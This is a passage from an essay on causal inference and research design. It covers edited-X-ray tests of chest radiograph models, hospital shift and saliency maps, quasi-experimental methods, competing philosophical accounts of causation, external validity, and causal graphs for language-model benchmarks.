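But the edited images also contained changes that were not in the instructions. Two radiologists examined 800 edited images, judged 93% of them realistic, and saw the requested finding in 89% to 99% of cases for the six findings used in the main tests. They also saw an enlarged heart in 92% of images edited to add only fluid in the lungs and in 35% to 50% of images with other findings, so a model that reports an enlarged heart in those images is correct.

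Editing may also leave traces that no radiologist can see. The study compared an untouched X-ray with an edited one, so any effect of the editing process would look like an effect of the added finding. Such traces could explain why two of the models tended to report fluid in the lungs whatever the tool had added. Running X-rays through the tool with an instruction to add nothing would provide a placebo.

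Cooke and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of real and edited X-rays. It outperformed a model trained only on real X-rays by 3% to 19% on data from two hospital systems. But the new model was trained on 136,000 extra images, so some of the improvement may have come from the additional data. A fairer control would add the same number of generated X-rays without the paired edits.

A simpler intervention is to replace the whole X-ray. Many newer systems answer written questions about an image, and the wording of a question can give away the answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark without the images. The model scored higher on the held-out questions than all the leading image models tested, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

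Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, audited eight systems with yes-or-no questions. They replaced each X-ray with one from another patient, for whom the right answer was either the same or the opposite. Four systems changed 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the right answer reversed, compared with 18% to 26% when it stayed the same. These four systems therefore responded to something in the image connected with the answer. Another system answered "yes" to every question.

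Swapping patients rules out the explanation that these four systems answer from the question alone. The systems could still be relying on drains or hospital markings, which may also differ in an X-ray with the opposite diagnosis.

### Moving to a new hospital

A model can't benefit from recognising its training hospital when it is tested at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two models on NIH data and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. One model's average AUC on the shared findings fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi.

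The score may have risen because the Hanoi labels contained fewer mistakes. Five radiologists had agreed on them, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports. A change of hospital alters the patients, the equipment and the labels together, so the higher score doesn't mean that the model worked better on Vietnamese patients.

Ranking patients well also didn't guarantee useful decisions. At the cut-off chosen with NIH data, the same model detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked Stanford's patients fairly well. Testing at a new hospital can't reveal a shortcut that exists at every hospital. Zech and colleagues note that a model relying on common medical practice, such as treating a pneumothorax with a drain, may do well everywhere and still be of little use.

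Hospitals may hope to spot shortcuts with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. These are importance scores for regions of an image. For one of the models, the arithmetic makes their limits plain:

average of the map over all locations = model's score − a constant

The map divides the score among parts of the image but adds no independent evidence that the score is right. It could help detect errors if wrong predictions relied on different parts of the image than correct ones, but false alarms were usually as concentrated on the chest as correct detections. Chapagai and colleagues fitted an error detector at the training hospital, and adding this concentration measure to the model's confidence never raised the detector's AUC by more than about 0.01. Refitting the detector with labelled cases from a new hospital sometimes made the measure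 useful for finding missed diagnoses, with gains of up to 0.05, but not for finding false alarms. A drain is also in the chest, so a map that highlights the chest can't show whether the model relied on signs of the disease or of its treatment.

### When nobody can assign the treatment

Researchers can edit an X-ray or a training set, but they can't ethically send asthma patients home to see how many die. To learn how treatments affect patients, they often have to use records of treatments that doctors chose. A study of such records is a quasi-experiment if its design is meant to rule out particular rival explanations.

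The simplest approach is to adjust for the recorded differences between patients, by matching similar patients or using a statistical model. Tjandra, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* that this requires every kind of patient to have some chance of receiving each treatment. If all asthma patients had gone to intensive care, the records would contain nothing about how they fare without it, and no algorithm could learn this from them. A model that predicts very accurately who gets the treatment is therefore a warning sign.

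Adjustment also assumes that there is no unmeasured confounder, which we can't confirm from the data. A sensitivity analysis estimates how strong such a confounder would have to be to explain the result. In the invented table, among patients without asthma, 4% of those in intensive care died, compared with 12% of those in ordinary care. Suppose that intensive care has no effect and that the unmeasured confounder is severity, with 20% of severe cases and 2% of mild cases dying. Severe cases would then have to make up 11% of the intensive care group and 56% of the ordinary care group to produce those death rates. Doctors usually send the sicker patients to intensive care, so severity would probably make intensive care look worse than it is.

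Adding more variables isn't always safer, because adjusting for one that the treatment changes, such as a patient's oxygen level the next day, can remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

Negative controls are comparisons where the treatment should have no effect. Suppose a study concludes that a new drug prevents deaths from pneumonia. If patients who took it also had fewer broken bones in the year before they started, they were probably healthier to begin with. The illnesses other than polio in the 1954 trial served a similar purpose. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes how researchers use such checks to rule out alternative explanations, but notes that some advise caution. Finding no difference is reassuring only if the suspected confounder would also have affected the control outcome.

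Tjandra and colleagues also recommend testing the method on an invented treatment that has no effect. A researcher could mark half the patients as "treated" by tossing coins and run the whole analysis. If it regularly finds an effect, the method is at fault. But a method can pass this test and still give the wrong answer about a real drug, because doctors might choose healthier patients for the drug, and random labels don't reproduce that bias.

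Regression discontinuity uses a cut-off in place of random assignment. Hospitals create many such cut-offs when they act on the scores of prediction models. Suppose a hospital admits everyone with a predicted risk of death of at least 5%. Patients at 4.9% and 5.1% should be almost alike, including in ways nobody has recorded. If the death rate is about 5% just below the cut-off and about 3.5% just above it, admission appears to prevent 1.5 deaths per 100 patients at that level of risk. *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology* contrasts this design with the usual adjustments, which assume that there is no unmeasured confounding, an assumption that cannot be tested.

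Difference-in-differences compares changes over time. Suppose one hospital starts sending all its asthma patients with pneumonia to intensive care, and their death rate falls from 20% to 9%. At a similar hospital with no new policy, it falls from 18% to 15%. The estimated effect is

(9 − 20) − (15 − 18) = −8 percentage points

Differences between the hospitals that stay constant over time cancel out, even if they are unmeasured. *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* explains that the design assumes parallel trends, meaning that no unobserved difference between the groups changes over time.

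| Method | Rival explanation it addresses | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | Recorded differences between patients | Any confounder that is missing or badly measured |
| Negative control | Hidden differences that also affect the control outcome | Hidden differences that affect only the real outcome |
| Invented treatment | Effects that the method itself creates | Confounding of the real treatment |
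| Regression discontinuity | Recorded and unrecorded differences that change smoothly at the cut-off | Doctors nudging scores across the line, or another rule with the same cut-off; the result covers only patients near it |
| Difference-in-differences | Lasting differences between groups and events that affect both equally | Another change that affects only one group |

Researchers use some of these designs more often than others. *Measuring impacts*, a review of healthcare evaluations, found 120 natural experiments or quasi-experiments with a strong comparison. Of these, 79% used difference-in-differences, matching or both, and only two used regression discontinuity, which requires a cut-off in the right place. Such a cut-off is harder to find than a set of records.

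Tjandra and colleagues think researchers should treat causal results from machine learning on patient records as hypotheses, which they can test in randomised trials or against known biology. A pneumonia trial could randomly assign patients to home or hospital care if their doctors were willing to treat them either way. It could not include asthma patients whom doctors expect to die without intensive care, so any estimate of what would happen to them at home would have to come from a weaker design.

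## Whether ruling out rivals is enough: objections and other accounts of causation

The cases so far all use one test: a causal claim stands when the study design leaves no plausible rival explanation. Critics object that nobody can list every rival, that a claim can pass the test in one setting and fail in another, and that researchers should draw their assumptions as a graph instead of listing threats. How much these objections matter depends partly on whether the test defines causation or only helps people find it.

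### What four accounts take a causal claim to mean

Causation can't be the same thing as ruling out rival explanations. Bacteria were causing stomach ulcers long before anyone had a good reason to doubt that stress and acid were to blame, and a false claim can go unchallenged for years because nobody has thought of the right rival. West and Thoemmes trace Campbell's definition of causation to the philosopher David Hume. They note that Donald Rubin, the statistician behind the modern use of potential outcomes, started from the same idea that X caused Y if Y would have been different without X. For Campbell, eliminating rivals is a way to find out whether Y would have been different.

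Campbell works from a list of known threats, while Rubin states assumptions from which the size of an effect follows mathematically. In Campbell's tradition, an extra design feature such as a second control group can show that a treatment helped, but often not by how much. Rubin's approach gives the size of the effect if the assumptions hold and otherwise gives a range, which may be so wide that only the direction of the effect is clear.

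In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward defines X as a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. An intervention counts only if it affects Y solely through X. Fisher's sugared teacups and the faulty ablation code that damaged every head in a layer both break this condition. Buijsman adds in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* that, on such an account, a good explanation also answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

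The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses structural models, in which an equation gives each variable as a function of its direct causes. The notation do(X = x) means setting X to x and leaving the other equations unchanged. For the pneumonia patients, P(death | home) is the death rate among those whom doctors chose to send home, while P(death | do(home)) is the rate if the hospital sent everyone home. The asthma rule was dangerous because a model that had learned the first kind of probability was about to guide a decision that depended on the second.

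| Account | What "X caused Y" means | What a researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell | Y would have been different without X | A design that leaves no plausible rival explanation |
| Rubin | Y(1) differs from Y(0) for a stated treatment and control | Knowledge of how units came to get the treatment, or assumptions about it |
| Woodward | Some intervention on X alone would change Y | An intervention, or evidence of what one would do |
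| Pearl | Setting X changes Y in a model of what depends on what | A causal graph, plus data |

All four accounts support a causal claim from the polio trial. Random assignment made vaccination independent of the potential outcomes, which is Rubin's condition. In Pearl's terms, it removed every influence of family income on who got the vaccine. It also meant that selection was no longer a plausible rival explanation, which is Campbell's concern. The placebo and blinding made it believable that the injection affected polio only through the vaccine, as Woodward requires.

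Pearl and the economist Guido Imbens disagree about causes that nobody can set directly, as in the dispute over whether race can be a treatment. Pearl thinks do(obesity = x) has a clear meaning even though diet, exercise and surgery may affect mortality differently. Imbens finds this unsatisfactory, and in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) he asks why anyone would care about an effect that isn't tied to an intervention we can envision. He recalls that a similar discussion of the "causal effect of child poverty", in a course he taught with Rubin, led to a study of lottery winners. Claims about the effect of a model's size have the same problem, because a developer can add layers or widen them, with or without more training data, and these changes may have different effects.

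The definitions also matter when either of two attention heads, A and B, can supply a name. In Campbell's sense, A made no difference, because B would have supplied the name without it. Under Woodward's account, a researcher can hold B at zero and then change A, which does change the output. Potential outcomes can express this too, with Y(a, b) as the output when A and B are set to particular values, but the researcher has to think of B first.

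Whichever account of causation we accept, a trial provides little information about a treatment's effect on any one individual. Suppose 60% of patients survive with a drug and 40% without it. These figures would arise if the drug saved 20% of patients and harmed nobody, but also if it saved 60% and killed the 40% who would have lived without it. Imbens points out that an experiment can't identify which patients would have survived under the other treatment, so identifying them requires further assumptions.

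### Rivals that nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that elimination is reliable only if the right answer is among the candidates. He doubts that it usually is, at least for fundamental theories, because scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they had while failing to think of a later one that the same evidence supported equally well. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

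Claims about a vaccine or a training method are more modest than theories of heredity or matter, and they go wrong in more familiar ways. Still, the ImageNet researchers suspected that their new photos were harder and checked for this, but noise in the check misled them. West and Thoemmes concede that nobody can prove the list of threats complete, although they think the discovery of new ones has nearly stopped. Campbell's answer was that scientists would eventually find the missing threats by criticising each other's work.

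That answer depends on critics being able to see the evidence, as they could with the ImageNet photos but not with METR's redacted evidence on Anthropic. It also depends on critics not all missing the same problems, which is a risk when nearly every study trains Qwen models. Dimmery and Munger (2025), in *Enough?*, make a related point about a paper that called randomised trials "enough" and causal identification in observational studies not enough. They agree that experiments are better, but regard calling them "enough" as a fundamentally sociological claim.

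We can describe what elimination achieves more exactly with Bayes' rule. An explanation's probability after a result is observed equals its prior probability times the probability of that result if the explanation were true, divided by the sum of these products for all the explanations.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the result | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.240 | 0.66 |
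| Rival A | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.07 |
| Rival B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.27 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.365 | 1.00 |

The result nearly eliminates rival A, which had been the most probable. It barely counts against rival B, which predicted the result fairly well. A sceptic with different priors will reach different posteriors, but both sides can see that they need a design under which B would probably give a different result. Plausibility still depends on who is judging, but the disagreement is now about particular numbers.

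The statistician Andrew Gelman draws a similar distinction in *Plenty of causal claims have to be true, but*, a blog post about an observational study. He had no idea whether the study's causal claim was true, and thought the data were "a bit relevant but not very". In the table's terms, the result was about as probable under the rivals as under the claim, so it should hardly change anyone's confidence in the claim.

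The posteriors in the table add up to 1 only because the calculation assumes there is no fourth explanation. Suppose we set aside a prior of 0.1 for something nobody has thought of, and shrink the other priors by a tenth to make room. If q is the probability of the result under this unlisted rival, the posterior for the causal claim is

0.216 / (0.3285 + 0.1q)

With q = 0 the answer is still 0.66. With q = 0.8 it falls to 0.53, and with q = 1 to 0.50. Repeating the study doesn't solve the problem. If the unlisted rival predicts each new result as well as the causal claim does, more results will eliminate A and B but leave the ratio of the causal claim to the unlisted rival at 0.27 to 0.1. The posterior for the causal claim then approaches 0.73 but never exceeds it.

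Nobody can work out q for an explanation they haven't thought of. Random assignment partly solves this problem, and I think it is the best defense of Campbell's view against Stanford.

Random assignment limits q for a whole class of rivals without anyone having to name them. Differences between the children before the polio draw, known or unknown, could have produced a gap as large as the one observed in only about one in a billion draws. If q is at most 0.05, the posterior in the example stays at about 0.65. Random assignment sets no such limit on what happens after the draw, such as doctors knowing which children got the vaccine, or on mistakes about what the treatment was.

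Sometimes there are signs of an unlisted rival. If the result had probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01 under the causal claim, A and B, Bayes' rule would still give A a posterior of 0.67. But the result's total probability would be only 0.015, and a result so improbable under every listed explanation suggests that the list is missing one. The jump in Qwen's scores after training with random rewards was a surprise of this kind.

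### From one place to another

In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright accept that a trial can show that a treatment is capable of working somewhere, but they argue that using the result anywhere else takes knowledge that the trial can't supply. They also criticise randomisation itself, on grounds close to those in the dispute over balance. Senn (2018), in *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain*, rejects some of those criticisms as invalid but much prefers their discussion of generalisation.

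Their argument starts from what they call support factors, the other conditions a cause needs to work, like the oxygen and dry leaves in the forest fire. If the effect on each unit is a function θ(w) of its support factors w, the average effect in the trial is the average of θ(w) over its units. Two populations have the same average effect only if θ(w) happens to have the same average in both.

Suppose a coding assistant cuts the time of programmers new to a project by 30% and adds 20% to the time of those who know it well, and that both groups have the same amount of work. In a firm where 80% are new, the average change is

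0.8 × (−30%) + 0.2 × 20% = −20%

In a firm where 20% are new, it is

0.2 × (−30%) + 0.8 × 20% = +10%

Flawless trials at the two firms would reach opposite conclusions, and both would be right.

Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of how far school attendance rises when governments pay families on condition that their children attend. The estimates vary widely, from −8 to +38 percentage points, though all but four are positive. The payments work in many countries because families want the money, don't much mind their children going to school, and have a school nearby, so they will fail where there is no school.

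Repeating a trial cannot replace such reasons. Deaton and Cartwright use Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that concludes from long experience that the farmer's arrival means food, until one morning he wrings its neck. A randomised trial would have led the chicken to the same conclusion. *When randomization is not enough* applies Cartwright's ideas to trials that reached different results for β-blockers, a type of heart drug. According to the paper, the drugs have a stable capacity to reduce the heart's demand for oxygen, but whether patients benefit depends on the population and the health system around them.

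Imbens has defended experiments against Deaton more than once. Imbens (2009), in *Better LATE Than Nothing*, supports the move in economics towards stronger internal validity and clearer descriptions of which population an estimate covers. The title refers to the local average treatment effect, which is the average effect on units whose treatment depends on their assignment. METR's first trial can illustrate it. Developers used AI in 83.6% of recorded tasks where they were allowed to and 5.6% of those where they weren't, so permission changed what they did in about 78% of tasks. A 19% slowdown is 0.174 on the log scale, and if permission affected time only through the use of AI, the effect on those tasks was

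0.174 / 0.78 ≈ 0.223

or about 25% more time. This describes a narrower group of tasks than "AI slows programmers down" does, but it is clear which group.

Imbens (2018), in *Comments On*, a reply to Deaton and Cartwright, credits attention to study design with greatly improving the credibility of empirical economics since the mid-1980s, and worries that their criticism could lead economists to pay less attention to design. This is a reason to keep running trials, which Deaton and Cartwright say they aren't against, but it doesn't answer the point about using the results elsewhere.

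Campbell's own camp largely accepts that point. Cook (2018), in *Twenty-six assumptions that have to be met if single random assignment experiments*, sets out to systematise and extend Deaton and Cartwright's argument, though he defines his subject as the effects of a cause that someone can manipulate, not as mechanisms. Cook had earlier proposed five principles for generalising, which West and Thoemmes summarise:

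- The study should resemble the cases of interest in their central features.
- Features that shouldn't matter should vary widely, as when researchers test a training method on several model families.
- The effect should appear where the theory predicts it and be absent from similar outcomes where it doesn't.
- Someone should be able to explain why the effect occurs.
- Conclusions within the range of conditions studied are safer than conclusions beyond it.

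Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025) go further in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*. They write a general causal claim as "α causes β in γ", where γ stands for the conditions, and argue that even a perfect trial can't establish it without assumptions about all three labels. In their invented example, a court in Riverside County, California, sends a randomly chosen half of its summoned jurors a standard reminder and the other half a postcard that threatens a fine. The threatening postcard raises turnout by 10%. The researchers repeat the experiment in richer Orange County, find no effect, and conclude that affluence cancels out the effect of the threat. But the threatening postcard may also have been longer, and its length may have raised turnout instead of the threat. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to counties, so the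 claim about affluence rests on a comparison of two places that differ in many ways.

Statisticians have developed methods for applying a study's results elsewhere. *Transporting* distinguishes generalising a result to the wider population that the sample came from and transporting it to a partly or completely different one. For the coding assistant, a simple method could be to measure the effect on new and experienced programmers separately, then reweight by their numbers at the second firm. This assumes that each group responds the same way in both places. Deaton and Cartwright doubt that this always holds, because the support factors themselves can differ, just as pressing a lever makes toast in a toaster but not in a car.

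Knowledge of mechanisms helps with this, but that knowledge also needs evidence. Doctors thought they understood why bacteria couldn't cause ulcers, and they were wrong. A mechanism is itself a set of causal claims, each with rival explanations, so Deaton and Cartwright's argument adds to the work of ruling out rivals rather than replacing it.

### Drawing the assumptions

Pearl's followers think that much of this work would go better with a graph. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to what it affects directly. Suppose a lab is studying whether a new training method gives high scores, and the truth is that it makes no difference. Teams with large budgets use the new method more often and also get higher scores. The lab publishes a run if it used the new method or scored high. The graph is

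method ← budget → score

method → publication ← score

Budget is a confounder. Publication is a collider, meaning both the treatment and the outcome affect it. Here are invented results for 400 runs.

| Runs compared | High scores with new method | High scores with old method | Apparent effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | +20 |
| Small budget | 10 of 50 (20%) | 30 of 150 (20%) | 0 |
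| Large budget | 90 of 150 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 0 |
| Small budget, published | 10 of 50 (20%) | 30 of 30 (100%) | −80 |
| Large budget, published | 90 of 150 (60%) | 30 of 30 (100%) | −40 |

Comparing runs with the same budget removes the false benefit. Looking only at published runs then makes the new method falsely appear harmful, because an old-method run had to score high to get published. Researchers can't tell from the numbers alone which adjustment removes bias and which adds it, but they can tell from the direction of the arrows in the causal graph. A researcher with Campbell's list might recognise the second problem as selection, but the graph shows it before anyone collects data.

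Graphs are harder to use when the arrows are in doubt. Pearl's best-known example is a study in which Rubin adjusted for seat-belt use when comparing smokers with non-smokers. In Pearl's graph, attitudes to social norms affect smoking and seat-belt use, while attitudes to safety affect seat-belt use and lung cancer. Seat-belt use is then a collider, and adjusting for it creates a false association between smoking and cancer.

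Imbens agrees that this follows from the graph but doubts that the graph is right. It has no arrow from attitudes toward safety to smoking, although people who worry about their health surely smoke less. With that arrow added, adjusting for seat belts introduces one bias and not adjusting leaves another, and the researcher has to guess which is smaller. Imbens also notes that in Pearl's version, comparisons among belt wearers and among non-wearers are both biased, but the two biases cancel out exactly in the combined group, which would be quite a coincidence.

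The general design-based reply is that every missing arrow in a causal graph is an assumption. Imbens thinks such assumptions are hard to defend in social science unless the design guarantees them. Random assignment guarantees some of them, because only chance can have an arrow into the treatment. Pearl, who calls himself a skeptic of the supremacy of randomised trials, leaves it to experts in each subject to judge whether a graph is right.

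Researchers can instead use software to infer the arrows from data, but the results are mixed. Buijsman describes a method that trains neural networks to imitate the data under different candidate graphs. In 100 runs on one dataset, it found one true arrow 54 times and drew it backwards 35 times. In 95 of the runs, it also included the same nonexistent arrow.

In *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)*, Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf (2025) propose that researchers draw causal graphs for language-model benchmarks. They think three simple patterns cover most of the problems. The first is a known confounder, such as overlap between test and training data. The second is a mediator, such as the wording of a prompt, which lies between the underlying problem and the model's answer. The third is a correlation with an unknown common cause. They want the graphs to be explicit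 enough for others to test and correct, even if they aren't perfect.

Their most useful example is a 2022 study by Razeghi and colleagues, who found that language models did better at arithmetic with numbers that appeared more often in their training data. In one causal graph, a number's frequency affects the model's accuracy. In another, an unknown third factor affects both. Razeghi and colleagues acknowledged that the correlation fits either graph. Someone who never looked at the training data might draw a third graph, in which some numbers are just more difficult, although the rules of arithmetic are the same for all of them.

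Drawing the graphs makes the disagreement clear, but settling it takes an experiment. A lab could choose numbers at random, add extra text containing them to the training data, and test whether the model gets better at arithmetic with those numbers than with the rest. Apart from the extra text, the two sets of numbers would then differ only by chance. The units would be numbers, so even a single training run would contain hundreds of them. However, practice with 37 might also help the model with 38, and this interference would make the effect of frequency look smaller than it is.
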